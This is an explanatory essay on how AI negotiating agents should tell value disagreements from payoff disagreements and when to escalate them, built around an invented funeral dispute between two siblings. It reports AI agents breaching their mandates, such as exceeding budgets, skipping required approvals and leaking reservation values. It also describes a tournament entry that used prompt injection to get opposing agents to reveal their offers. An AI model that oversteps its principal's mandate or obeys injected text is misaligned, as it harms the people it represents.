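# When automated agents should settle a value disagreement themselves and when they should escalate it

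## What is at stake when two people's agents disagree?

In automated negotiation, software makes, answers and accepts offers for people or organisations. Research on it goes back to the early 1980s, and large companies now use it to agree terms with their suppliers. The software is called an agent. Today it usually runs on a large language model, a program trained on text that can hold a conversation and operate other software. The person or organisation the agent acts for and answers to is its principal. A person who does the same job as the agent, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, is a human representative.

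When two agents disagree, each can either settle or escalate. Settling means reaching a binding agreement with the other agent without first asking the principals. Escalating means handing the decision back to one or more principals, or to a third party they have accepted. Many disagreements are about who gets how much, and can be resolved by offering one side enough of something else. In others, the two sides disagree about which principle should govern the decision, and would still disagree however the gains and losses were divided. An agent that treats the second kind of disagreement as the first may trade away something its principal would never have agreed to give up.

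### A funeral arranged by two agents

In this invented case, a sister and brother, Mara and Tom, have each told an agent to arrange their father's funeral with the other's agent. The funeral home has provisionally booked a Tuesday and will keep that date unless both siblings agree to another. Mara values a Saturday service at 300 dollars more than the Tuesday one, while Tom values the Tuesday service at 100 dollars more than a Saturday one.

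Suppose Mara's agent offers Tom *p* dollars in return for the Saturday. Mara gains 300 − *p* dollars and Tom gains *p* − 100, so any payment between 100 and 300 dollars leaves both siblings better off than the Tuesday would. Negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. The siblings gain 200 dollars in total whatever the payment, which only affects how they split it. If Mara pays 200 dollars, each gains 100, whereas if she pays 120, she gains 180 and Tom gains 20.

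The ends of the range come from each side's reservation value, which is what having no agreement is worth to that principal and therefore the least an acceptable deal must offer. If the siblings do not agree on a date, they keep the Tuesday and nobody pays. Mara should therefore pay no more than 300 dollars, and Tom should accept no less than 100. If the Saturday had been worth only 80 dollars to Mara, no amount would have suited them both, and two competent agents would have kept the Tuesday.

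The agents must also decide whether to have the father cremated. Mara holds that her religion forbids cremation, while Tom holds that they must honour their father's stated wish for it. Neither has put a dollar value on this, and it is hard to see how one would help. Two hundred dollars compensates Tom for a date he likes less, but it does not make cremation permissible in Mara's religion or change what their father asked for. Nobody can undo a cremation, and there is no provisional booking to fall back on.

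The trouble becomes clear when the agents bargain over both matters together. Tom's agent might work out that Mara badly wants the Saturday and offer it in exchange for cremation. Negotiators call this logrolling (each side gives way on what it cares about less), and in most bargaining it is good practice. If Mara's agent had given her objection to cremation a modest weight, it would accept the trade, and by its own calculation she would be better off.

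### What the agent may decide alone

A principal limits an agent through its mandate, the set of decisions the agent has authority to make. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on delegation to AI systems, defines the mandate as a record that the principal creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke. It covers the goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and any constraints. According to the paper, the agent has to translate the mandate into its own internal objects, and the translation may differ from what the principal meant, which then affects the agent's later behaviour. Mara may never have written "no cremation" in her instructions, because to her it was obvious.

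*Agentic Interactions* (2026) describes an experimental marketplace in which people wrote instructions for buyer and seller agents, which then bargained for them. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person, and they differed according to who had written the instructions, although the agents had no access to the writers' characteristics. Some people were better than others at getting an agent to pursue what they wanted, and this made a measurable difference to the outcomes.

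Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, defines the mandate with two numbers. The agent may accept any offer at or above an upper threshold on its own, must ask first about offers between that threshold and the reservation value, and must never accept an offer below the reservation value. Mara might, for example, let her agent pay Tom up to 150 dollars without asking and require it to check with her for anything from there to 300. Liu tested 17 language models on this arrangement in simulated refund claims, hospital bills, private sales and similar disputes. Of the agreements the models reached, 48 percent breached at least one duty to the principal, because the terms were worse than the principal's limit, a required approval was missing, or the agent disclosed something it should have kept private. Reaching a deal is therefore weak evidence that an agent represented its principal faithfully.

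These rates do not apply directly to the strongest current systems, because Liu used openly available models of at most 120 billion parameters, with extended reasoning off or set low. The best of these models handled 75 percent of the scenarios correctly and without a breach. A simple rule-based agent handled 92 percent, so the task was feasible. In 2 to 23 percent of episodes, depending on the model, the agent committed the failure most specific to delegation: it accepted an offer in the ask-first band without asking, or shared a protected document without consent.

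Most models disclosed the reservation value even more often, and doing so hurts the principal. When Liu added one sentence stating the principal's limit to the rule-based agent's messages, the agent's average share of the available gain fell from 0.70 to zero. The scripted opponent exploited the disclosure more aggressively than current language models usually do, but any opponent that learns the limit can use it in the same way. Once Tom's agent knows that Mara would pay up to 300 dollars, it can hold out for 300, which leaves her no better off with the Saturday than with the Tuesday she already had.

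### Asking too little and asking too much

Since the 1970s, economists have studied what goes wrong when one party acts for another. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *What is Principal Agent Theory?*, traces the trouble to differences in preferences, incentives or information between the representative and the principal. A software agent's training can give it something like a divided loyalty, even though it earns no commission. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, argue that developers have built language models to help whoever is talking to them. In a negotiation, that is the counterparty, whose interests may conflict with the principal's.

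Their worked example is a used-car sale. The seller asks 15,000 dollars, gives her agent a minimum of 12,000, and tells it not to reveal the minimum or her eagerness to sell. The buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, and the agent names 12,000. The buyer then offers 11,500 in cash, take it or leave it, and the agent agrees, adding that the seller seems motivated. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports research in which a buyer's agent broke a simpler instruction in a real purchase. It had a budget of 500 dollars for an iPhone and committed to paying 900.

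"Real" here means only that an agent completed the deal in an experiment. Both failures cost money, and a principal can at least measure that loss. If Mara's agent had conceded the cremation instead, she would have had nothing comparable to recover.

Asking the user before every concession, the obvious remedy, creates a burden of its own. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) point out in *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* that an agent must question its user to represent them well, but users are often unwilling or unable to answer at length. They call this burden "user bother" and warn of fatigue. An agent that consulted Mara about the flowers, the parking and each ten-dollar step in the payment would save her no work compared with telephoning Tom herself.

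Constant requests for approval can also weaken the control they are meant to provide. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that on tasks with dozens of actions, repeated requests cause friction and users sometimes stop paying attention to them. A grieving daughter who has approved thirty trivial requests may approve the thirty-first, about cremation, without reading it. Liu's benchmark does not measure this effect, since each question uses up one turn and the simulated principal always answers.

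### Two principals and no common superior

So far the difficulty has been between one agent and its own principal. Suppose Mara were arranging the funeral alone, with one agent handling the catering and another the service. If the two agents disagreed, she could easily settle it, since either could ask her to decide. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different people, calls this the single-principal case. In the multi-principal case, at least two independent principals each have an agent, and no principal has authority over another's agent.

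Escalation then no longer guarantees an answer. When the agents ask their principals about cremation, Mara says no and Tom says yes. Both agents have acted loyally and know what their principals want, but the disagreement remains. Qian and colleagues name three remaining ways to resolve it: the principals can agree with each other, apply a policy they accepted beforehand, or turn to an arbiter, a third party they have agreed to let decide. Each of these requires the consent of both siblings.

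Sharing one agent would not remove the siblings' problem. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that an agent serving several people needs an explicit rule for deciding between them when their aims conflict. Training for a single user does not supply such a rule, and the paper warns that without one, a model may favour whoever words a request more assertively. The decision about cremation could then depend on which sibling writes more forcefully, possibly without either of them noticing.

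### How far agents already bargain for people

In 2017 Baarslag and colleagues wrote that truly autonomous negotiators were rare outside the laboratory. An early large deployment was at Walmart, where a chatbot from the company Pactum negotiated with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. The contracts were small and covered equipment Walmart uses itself, and people negotiated for the suppliers. By 2026 Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were all using agents for supplier deals at scale, MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) adds that the terms the agents reach are binding, and that companies are still working out how much authority to give the software.

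Supplier deals show that firms will let agents negotiate for them, though not all of these deals have an agent on both sides. The largest body of evidence on agents bargaining with each other comes from an online competition that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held in February 2025. Participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, tested them on the sale of a used lamp, and entered them in a round-robin tournament. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh describes its three scenarios: a buyer and a seller bargaining over a chair, a landlord and a tenant over a rental contract, and a recruiter and a candidate over terms of employment. The competition produced more than 180,000 negotiations.

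Agents instructed to be warm and empathetic generally did better than ruthless ones, contrary to what many entrants expected, largely because they kept the other side talking until there was a deal. One agent whose instructions said that only winning mattered drove away so many counterparts that it also struggled to claim value for itself. The overall winner prepared methodically before each negotiation, working out its aims, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away.

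Another strong performer, Inject+Voss, relied on prompt injection, planting text in a message so that the other agent would treat it as an instruction. It asked opposing agents to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and assured them that it would not see the answers. Some complied. A human representative would probably have recognised the trick, so giving an agent authority to settle carries a risk that older advice on choosing a representative does not cover.

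All the agents in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and models have improved considerably since. *PieArena* (2026), which tests models on business-school negotiation cases, finds that leading models now perform at the level of MBA students. The scoring is a greater limitation for this question. Every possible deal in the MIT scenarios had a value in dollars or points, and so did walking away. The tournament could therefore test how well agents find and divide gains like the 200 dollars in the siblings' Saturday, but not whether an agent would notice that cremation did not belong in the same calculation.

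Companies tend to set the limits of a mandate in money too. Vladimir Keil, who heads the procurement start-up Lio, gave a vendor's account of this in an October 2026 interview (reported in Chinese by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*). He said customers begin by approving each of the agent's proposals on purchases of 10,000 or 20,000 dollars. As they come to trust it, they let it negotiate alone on larger sums, up to hundreds of thousands, while people stay involved in strategic contracts worth hundreds of millions. Spending limits are a sensible way to contain losses when only money is at risk. In the funeral case, such a limit would stop the agent from ordering an extravagant coffin, but it would let the agent agree to the cremation if the price was low enough.

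## How does a disagreement over principles differ from one over payoffs?

Aubert (1963), in *Competition and dissensus*, drew this distinction between competition, in which two people want the same scarce thing, and dissensus, in which they disagree about what is right or true. He argued that the two call for different kinds of resolution. Mara and Tom are in competition over the date of their father's funeral, because it can take place on only one day. They are in dissensus over cremation, because each thinks the other is about to do wrong by their father.

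Competition of this kind is a payoff disagreement, while a disagreement over which principle should govern a decision is a value disagreement. One way to tell them apart is to hold the principles fixed, change the payments and see whether the disagreement goes away. When Mara raises her offer for the Saturday from 50 dollars to 200, Tom has no further reason to object. If she offered him 20,000 dollars to give up the cremation, he might conceivably take it, but he would still believe they had betrayed their father.

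A protected value is, more narrowly, one that its holder refuses to trade for money or convenience. Much of the literature calls this a "sacred value", although such values need not be religious or even very serious. Program on Negotiation's *Is the Issue Really Sacred?* introduces the psychologist Philip Tetlock's use of the term with a cartoon in which a dinner guest hands the host the $20 he had meant to spend on wine. The host is no worse off, but most people would still find the gesture rude.

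Value disagreements and protected values do not always occur together. Mara and Tom might both refuse to sell their father's medals, in which case they share a protected value and have nothing to argue about. Two managers might disagree on principle about whether pay should follow seniority or merit, yet accept a formula that mixes the two because neither treats their principle as untouchable. Agreement is hardest when both sides of a value disagreement are defending protected values, as Mara and Tom are over cremation.

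Values can also drive disputes about resources. Druckman and Zechmeister (1973), in *Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, define a conflict of interest as a difference in how two parties prefer to distribute a scarce resource. They propose that the conflict intensifies when the parties explicitly derive their positions from a disagreement over values. It intensifies further as the members of each side come to think alike, while loyalties that cut across the two sides limit it. Suppose the siblings disagree over whether to spend 3,000 dollars of the estate on a headstone. They could easily settle on 1,500, but compromise becomes harder once Mara calls the headstone a religious duty and Tom says their father's modesty forbids it.

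### Facts, plans and priorities

People also disagree about facts, plans and priorities, and an agent that responds to all of these by making offers will often bargain over the wrong thing. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues argue in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may require negotiation.

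All of these disagreements could come up in planning the funeral. If Mara doubts that her father ever asked for cremation, the agents should look for the will or ask his solicitor, since a payment between the siblings wouldn't establish what he asked for. If both siblings want their elderly relatives to attend but one proposes a coach and the other taxis, the agents can compare how well each plan would get the relatives there. If Mara cares most about the music and Tom about the reception, they have different priorities, and their agents can agree to let Mara choose the music and Tom plan the reception.

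Mirsky and colleagues name no comparable procedure for values. They note that people may legitimately rank values differently, and that combining their positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. For example, an agent that averaged two opposite answers and reported "the family prefers cremation" would hide whose priorities it had followed.

Learning a new fact sometimes settles what to do without settling the disagreement over principles. If a later letter showed that the father had changed his mind and wanted a burial, Tom and Mara would both support burial, each on their own principle. They would still disagree about whether a parent's wish outranks a religious rule, but they could arrange the funeral without resolving that. If the letter instead confirmed his request for cremation, Mara would still object, because her objection doesn't depend on what her father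 wanted.

Disagreements over priorities are harder to separate from disagreements over values, because in both cases two people may care about all the same things and differ only in how much each thing counts. The two kinds of disagreement differ in whether a large enough gain on one matter can make up for a loss on another, a distinction that can be stated formally.

### Weights, constraints and strict rankings

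Negotiation software commonly represents what a principal wants as a weighted sum. A possible agreement gets a score *x* on each issue, each issue has a weight *w*, and the total worth of the agreement is

*U* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

If the weights are positive and the scores can rise far enough, a gain on one issue can make up for any loss on the other. Losing one unit on the first issue lowers the total by *w*₁, and gaining *w*₁/*w*₂ units on the second exactly offsets that. This ratio is a rate of exchange, and logrolling works because two people usually have different rates.

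The same arithmetic leads Mara's agent to accept cremation in exchange for a Saturday. If it has guessed that avoiding cremation is worth 250 dollars to her, the offer scores 300 − 250 = 50 more than a burial on the Tuesday. A larger weight only raises the payment needed for the agent to agree to cremation. If the agent values avoiding cremation at 10,000 dollars, it rejects this offer but accepts cremation in exchange for the Saturday plus any payment above 9,700 dollars.

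With a hard constraint, by contrast, the agent first discards every agreement that includes cremation and then uses the weighted sum to choose among the rest. Money can still affect the choice of date, flowers and reception, but no amount of it can make the agent accept cremation.

The agent could instead use a strict ranking of concerns, which economists call a lexicographic preference after the way a dictionary orders words. It compares two agreements on the most important concern and looks at the next only if they tie. Mara's agent would first compare how well the agreements respect her religion, and would consider dates and money only if they respect it equally.

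Constraints and rankings give the same answer whenever some agreement fully satisfies the rule, but they fail in different ways. If every option breaks the rule to some degree, a constraint excludes them all, while a ranking still lets the agent choose the least bad one. A ranking gives absurd results when the top concern is measured in fine degrees. An agent that put "respect for our father's wishes" first and scored it from one to a hundred would spend the entire estate to raise the score from 98 to 99.

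Two principals can settle only if some agreement is acceptable to both. If Mara rules out cremation, Tom rules out burial, and there is no other option, the zone of possible agreement is empty and no payment can change that. A protected value on one side does not prevent a settlement by itself. If Tom merely prefers cremation, and values it at 1,000 dollars, Mara could pay him a little more than that to accept a burial without giving up anything she protects.

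Holding a value that can't be traded weakens a party's bargaining position. Once Tom's agent learns that Mara won't accept cremation on any terms, it can ask for nearly everything she is able to give in return for ruling it out. But a party without such a value gains by pretending to have one, because an opponent who believes that cremation is out of the question will stop asking for it. So when the other side says "never", an agent may be facing either a conviction or a bargaining tactic.

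We can't tell from refusals alone which model fits a person. If nobody in the dispute can offer Mara more than 50,000 dollars in total benefits, an agent that values cremation at 50,001 dollars will refuse exactly the same offers as one with a hard constraint. But the models differ in how she should feel as the offers improve, since each extra dollar makes a bad deal slightly less bad under a weighted sum but should leave her indifferent under a constraint.

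### What happens when someone adds money

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, found a reaction that neither model predicts. They ran experiments within surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed the compromises in question, such as giving up land, sovereignty over East Jerusalem, or the right of refugees to return to their former homes in Israel.

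The researchers separated those who merely opposed a compromise from "moral absolutists", who ruled it out however great the benefit to their people. Moral absolutists made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and roughly 80 percent of the refugees.

Each participant then responded to a hypothetical peace deal in one of three versions, chosen at random. The "taboo" version asked for a painful compromise in return for peace. "Taboo+" added a material benefit, and the "symbolic" version instead added a concession by the other side over something sacred to it. Two of the six experiments used these terms:

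| Version | Settlers | Palestinian students |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees; there are two states | There are two states, and Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem |
| Taboo+ | The same, and the United States pays Israel 1 billion dollars a year for 100 years | The same, and Israel pays each Palestinian family 1,000 dollars a year for 10 years |
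| Symbolic | The taboo deal, and Palestinians give up any claim to their right of return | The taboo deal, and Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The added benefit lowered anger and support for violent opposition to the deal among participants who were not absolutists, as a weighted sum predicts, but raised both among absolutists. This pattern appeared in every experiment with settlers and students, and absolutist refugees reacted the same way. It also held when one of the settler deals offered a life in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism, instead of money.

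Ginges and colleagues had predicted this. In their account, people follow a moral rule against measuring such commitments in material terms, and the more obvious an attempt to do so is, the more it outrages them. The offer is then offensive in itself, apart from the compromise it is meant to pay for. If Mara sees burial this way, raising the bid from 500 dollars to 5,000 brings Tom's agent no closer to a deal and may well move it further away.

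Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect, although the researchers designed them to add nothing material. The settlers' basic deal already said that Israel would absorb no refugees, so the Palestinians' renunciation had no practical effect. Among absolutist students, such concessions roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust at the deal. Intense support for a violent response fell by a factor of about four among settlers, and the odds that refugees would report joy at a suicide attack roughly halved. The concessions did not appear to make participants more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully and successfully, which counts against the explanation that people simply read them as a sign of good faith.

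These results concern feelings about imagined deals, and people who felt less outrage would not necessarily have accepted the deal. The researchers also chose groups at the centre of a violent conflict, so the effects could be much larger or smaller in a family or a company. Still, the direction of the effects suggests that a bargaining agent's usual approach of improving an offer until the other side accepts can make things worse when the issue is a protected value.

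Protected values may still be comparable with one another. Ginges and colleagues deny that sacred values are infinitely valuable, since earlier experiments suggest that people can trade one against another when the two conflict. Mara might accept a delay that her religion discourages in order to secure the burial it requires, and see nothing shameful in the choice. A single hard constraint cannot describe this, so a better description would allow trades among protected values but forbid trades between them and money.

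### Bargaining from values over the same payoffs

Laboratory studies of less violent disputes find a similar but usually milder difference in behaviour. In *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, Harinck and Druckman (2017) had 127 pairs negotiate a conflict over either resources or values. The pairs negotiating over values generally got less in total. Differences in how much negotiators tried to force their own position through and how much they traded concessions across issues (logrolling) helped to explain the gap.

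Before negotiating, some pairs went through one of three interventions. When the intervention asked negotiators to think positively about their counterpart, the pattern reversed and the value pairs did better than the resource pairs. Stressing what the two had in common produced no such gain. Values therefore do not determine the result of a negotiation, and what looks like a clash of principles may partly be hostility towards the person who holds the opposing principle. This is of limited use in the cremation case, because Mara and Tom could be fond of each other and still give opposite answers.

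*Whatever we negotiate is not what I like* (Schuster, Majer and Trötschel, 2020) reports two preregistered experiments, with 176 and 310 participants, on negotiating over values that differ but do not oppose each other. Negotiators acting on values were more averse to trade-offs and offered more compromises than those acting on benefits such as profit. In the second experiment, they also achieved lower individual and joint outcomes. In both experiments, they saw a clash of values where none existed, and this perception made them less satisfied with the agreement, even when the researchers controlled for how good it was.

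*Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022), a later study with 253 participants, shows how the task works. Each participant ran a travel company and had to agree with another company on four of twelve hotel sites. Half the participants learned that their company had a code of values favouring sustainable travel. The others learned that their company's customers wanted nightlife. Each company had three priorities, weighted three, two and one, and a table showed each site's total score across them. The other company was a simulation that made the same opening demands to everyone and would finally accept only the best joint solution.

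Participants acting on values proposed an average of 2.68 compromise sites in eight proposals, compared with 1.71 for the others. Neither company particularly wanted these sites. A compromise gives each side a little on everything, while a trade-off lets each side win where it cares most. The earlier aversion to trade-offs did not appear this time. Schuster and colleagues suggest that participants in an online study may have paid too little attention to the scores for a difference to show.

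Among those who reached the best joint solution, the value group rated the negotiation 4.79 on a seven-point scale and the benefit group rated it 5.47. The gap largely disappeared when participants first read a short text urging them to be collaborative, curious and creative. The text did not make the value group less inclined to propose compromises.

The structure of the task matters more for agents than any of these averages. Both groups had a weighted sum and a good trade available. By the earlier definitions, everyone in the study faced a payoff disagreement, but one group approached it as if it were about values. The experiments therefore measure what happens when people care about an issue for moral reasons, not how they bargain under a real constraint, which would presumably be harder.

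An agent can treat something as negotiable when its principal would never give it up. It can also see a principle at stake where there is none, and pass up a trade that would have served both sides. Even the highest-scoring deal available may disappoint a principal who sees the matter as a moral one.

Tactics that work in disputes over payoffs also tend to work less well in disputes over values. *Be hard on the interests and soft on the values*, a set of experiments from 2012, confirms that negotiators tend to concede to an angry opponent when interests are at stake, but finds that anger is likely to backfire in a value conflict, where people consider it more unfair. *Between a rock and a hard place* (Illes, 2021) cites earlier figures according to which mediation resolved 70 percent of resource conflicts but about 50 percent of ideological ones.

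### Disputes that mix the two

Few real disputes are purely about principles or purely about payoffs. Illes describes a continuum, proposed by Druckman and others in the 1970s, from pure conflicts over resources to pure conflicts over values. Even an argument about money can depend on beliefs about the right way to divide it.

In one of Illes's own cases, a man complained that his neighbours, a married couple, were noisy late at night. As the mediator listened, it emerged that he was really reporting domestic violence. His culture condemned it, and he said theirs treated it as more ordinary. The wife wanted him to stay out of it. Two agents given only the noise complaint could have agreed on silence after eleven o'clock and reported the dispute settled without learning of the violence.

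Agents can separate the parts of a mixed dispute, but the order in which they handle them matters. Suppose a burial costs 6,000 dollars more than a cremation. How to split the difference is a payoff disagreement, and one sibling's share could be anything from zero to 6,000 dollars. But if the agents settle this first, Tom's agreement to contribute 2,000 dollars may appear to be agreement to the burial itself. The agents could avoid this by making the split apply only if the siblings later choose burial.

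The same people can disagree over payoffs on one issue and over principles on another. Avruch (2006), in *Toward an Expanded "Canon" of Negotiation Theory*, describes conflict-resolution workshops that his colleague Wallace Warfield ran in Rwanda after the genocide. Hutu and Tutsi participants could negotiate over interests in an exercise about an organisation, but they struggled to find common ground when they turned to the genocide and forgiveness. Labelling the parties or the whole dispute as only one kind of disagreement would have been wrong for part of the workshop.

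### Do protected values have a price after all?

A sceptic could deny that values are a separate category. Avruch attributes this view to Dean Pruitt and Sung Hee Kim, who hold that every interest rests on deeper ones, down to basic interests such as security, identity and justice. Negotiators then need only move up or down this hierarchy until they find interests they can reconcile. On this view, an apparent value disagreement would be a payoff disagreement that nobody has analysed far enough.

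Avruch gives the example of a couple who belong to different religions and must decide in which to raise their child. Both are devout, and each may believe that only one tradition leads to salvation. They cannot divide the child, and alternating religions by month would be absurd. They could choose whichever religion offers better prospects in their society, much as Henri IV of France, a Protestant, became a Catholic to gain Paris. But that treats religion as an interest, which should offend both parents if they believe what they say they do. Avruch concedes that he has no decisive answer to whether the couple can negotiate at all. His example does show that people who look for deeper interests beneath a disagreement may not find any.

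People's behaviour raises another doubt. Some researchers speak of "pseudo-sacred" issues, which Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management* describes as off-limits under some conditions but not all. Ginges and colleagues trace the claim to experiments by Tetlock and others in which participants gave up supposedly absolute commitments fairly easily. On this view, people are skilled at finding ways to compromise when a value becomes too burdensome to keep or giving it up becomes rewarding enough.

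Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The reality and myth of sacred issues in ideologically-based negotiations*, tested whether negotiators' firmness on sacred issues depends on their bargaining power. When negotiators believed they had weak alternatives to a deal, sacred issues had no effect on the outcome or on how they saw their opponent. The researchers conclude that whether people act on a principle may depend on how good their alternatives are. If the local authority would cremate their father within a week unless the siblings agreed, Mara might accept terms she would otherwise refuse to discuss.

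Ginges and colleagues reply that the earlier experiments mostly gave North American students unrealistic scenarios about issues they did not care about. Their own surveys asked people about issues central to their lives, and an offer of 100 billion dollars over a century made absolutist settlers angrier. This is good evidence that some people do not simply give such an issue a large weight and trade it off against money, because the offer should then have made them less opposed. The surveys do not show that these people would hold out under every kind of pressure, since no participant had to live with the consequences of refusing.

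The two findings are compatible. People can regard a value as beyond price, resent every offer for it, and still give way when they have no tolerable alternative. An agent cannot infer a rate of exchange from a concession made under duress. Even if Mara would accept cremation when the only alternative was worse, she might not accept it for 300 dollars and a Saturday, and she has not thereby authorised her agent to decide when her alternatives have become bad enough.

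The objection does rule out taking every declaration of principle at face value, because some people who say "never" mean "not on these terms", and others are bluffing. However, mistaking a conviction for a bluff is the more harmful error. If Tom's agent does this and keeps bidding, it may cause the outrage that Ginges and colleagues measured, whereas believing a bluff means missing a bargain that it can perhaps still recover later.

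### Fifty-five possible deals

Recent evidence from the same conflict appears to point the other way. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, surveyed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis between March and May 2022, before the attack of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed. They described peace deals by eight components, including settlements, a Palestinian state, access to holy sites and the location of the capitals. Each component either stayed as it was or changed in a specified way, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible deals. They estimated that both populations preferred 55 of these to the status quo.

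All 55 deals included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people. The deal with the highest joint gains also included freedom of movement, open access to holy sites and the release of an agreed number of prisoners. It left settlement building, military control, the capitals and water rights unchanged, so it did not include an independent Palestinian state. Several of these issues resemble ones that Ginges and colleagues had found people treat as sacred, yet here they seem to fit into an ordinary bargain.

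The method used to obtain the number explains much of this. Each respondent ranked eight deals and then placed the status quo among them. From the rankings, Cavatorta and colleagues estimated how much each component added to or subtracted from a deal's appeal, then summed the eight figures to score all 256 deals. This is the weighted sum described above. They state their assumption that respondents can make trade-offs between components and that the value of each component does not depend on the others. Such a model cannot represent a component that somebody would refuse whatever else the deal offered. It would treat the refusal as a large negative number and average it with the other respondents' values.

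Averaging can hide an objection on principle. Suppose three people in a group of four each gain 2 points from a deal, while the fourth considers it forbidden, which the model scores as −4. The average is +0.5, so the deal counts as better for the group than the status quo, even though the fourth person has not agreed to it.

In the survey, a quarter of the Israelis ranked the status quo above every deal they saw. A far smaller share of the Palestinians did, and 41 percent of all the Palestinians ranked it last. Some of these Israelis may have been defending a principle, and others may simply have disliked the deals they saw, but the survey can't identify with certainty which were which. Israelis who had been victims of the conflict, or knew someone who had, shared fewer than 30 acceptable deals with the Palestinians, compared with 99 for other Israelis. Their additional resistance was mainly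 to the terms on settlements and the capital.

The two studies also sampled different people. Ginges and colleagues sought out settlers, refugees and politically active students, while Cavatorta and colleagues aimed to represent both populations as a whole. Most of a population can accept a bargain even when some members hold the same issues sacred. The 55 deals are therefore useful to a government that needs majority support, and they are a reason not to declare a conflict hopeless because its most committed participants refuse to bargain. But an agent acting for one person answers only to that person, so Mara's agent can't agree to a cremation in return for a more convenient date just because most people in her town might accept that trade.

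## Can an agent tell which kind of disagreement it faces?

Both agents need to know whether Mara would give up her objection to cremation in exchange for something else. Her own agent can ask her why she objects. Tom's agent sees only which offers her agent rejects and any explanation it gives for rejecting them, and Mara might gain by exaggerating.

### Four signs and how they mislead

The most obvious sign is a refusal that doesn't soften as the offer rises. If Tom's agent offers 500 dollars, then 1,000, then 5,000, and gets the same refusal each time, Mara is probably not weighing cremation against money. But people also hold out when they have the bargaining power to do so, as Tenbrunsel and colleagues found in an experiment. They had 212 business students negotiate in pairs over logging on land sacred to a Dakota tribe. The students playing the tribe lost 800 points for each grove that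 was clear-cut and gained 400 for each educational facility the loggers paid for, so two facilities made up for one grove.

Before negotiating, about half the students were told to write as passionate an essay as they could on the principles at stake. The others wrote only about how they would approach the negotiation. Among pairs in which both students expected to win in court, 21 percent of those who had written about principles failed to reach a deal, compared with 4 percent of the others. An agent watching the failed negotiations might have concluded that the students considered the land priceless, although every grove had a set value on their own score sheets.

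Another sign is that a person describes their reasons as duties, using words such as "must" and "forbidden". But people also use such language for strong preferences and even in disputes about money, as in Tenbrunsel and colleagues' example, "As a matter of principle, I will not give that crook a dime!"

Religious language is not conclusive either. The Program on Negotiation contrasts two indigenous peoples. The Yavapai did not negotiate over a dam planned on their ancestral land. One Yavapai teenager said, "The land is our mother. You don't sell your mother." The Lacandon Maya believe that felling a tree removes a star from the sky, but they let the Mexican government harvest part of their forest on terms that they said kept as many stars in the sky as possible. An agent can also make the opposite mistake, because people sometimes give practical reasons for a principled objection. Mara might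 object to cremation on principle but tell Tom that it would upset their aunts, because she expects that reason to cause less of an argument.

Offence at an offer of payment is stronger evidence. Tenbrunsel and colleagues describe work by Tetlock and others in which people who considered a trade in human body parts were angrier than people who considered paying a cleaner, and more willing to cut off anyone who would permit the trade. But people may be offended only by the amount or by how the offer was made. Tom might be insulted by 20 dollars for giving up the Tuesday and content with 200. Offence is even weaker evidence when agents speak for people, because a language model can write an indignant message on instruction, and an agent that has learned to be polite may leave its principal's real anger out of the reply.

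Finally, a person may object to how a decision is made. Suppose Tom complains that Mara called the funeral home without consulting him. He may believe that neither child has the right to decide alone, or he may feel left out, in which case an apology and a say in the remaining arrangements would probably be enough. He may also dislike the date and be using the complaint to reopen it. It helps to ask whether he would still object if Mara's call had produced the result he wanted.

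Even a fairly reliable sign that a refusal is principled will usually be wrong if such refusals are rare. In an invented example, 10 of 200 refusals rest on a protected value, and the sign appears in 90 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. That makes 9 principled refusals and 38 ordinary ones, so a refusal with the sign has only a 19 percent chance of being principled. An agent that treats all 47 as principled gives up on 38 possible trades, while one that ignores the sign tries to bargain over 9 protected values. The same problem arises wherever most refusals are ordinary haggling, as most presumably are in supplier contracts.

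### Testing an objection without offering money

Tom's agent could keep raising its bid to see whether Mara would accept any amount. This test interferes with what it measures, because added money can anger people who hold a protected value, as Ginges and colleagues found. According to Scientific American, such people also become "increasingly inflexible". If Mara learns that her brother has bid 5,000 dollars for permission to cremate their father, she may refuse to discuss the Saturday as well. Tom's agent would still not know whether she was angry because the bid violated a principle or because it was crude.

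Mara's own agent can ask her privately, without mentioning a price. It might first ask whether she would still object to a cremation if it cost the same as a burial and took place on the same day. She says she would, so neither the money nor the date explains her objection. The agent asks what would be wrong with a cremation, and she says her faith requires the body to be buried whole. It then asks whether she would accept one under any circumstances. After some thought, she says she would if a public-health order required it. Finally, the agent asks whether she wants to hear proposals that combine cremation with other things, and she tells it to turn them down.

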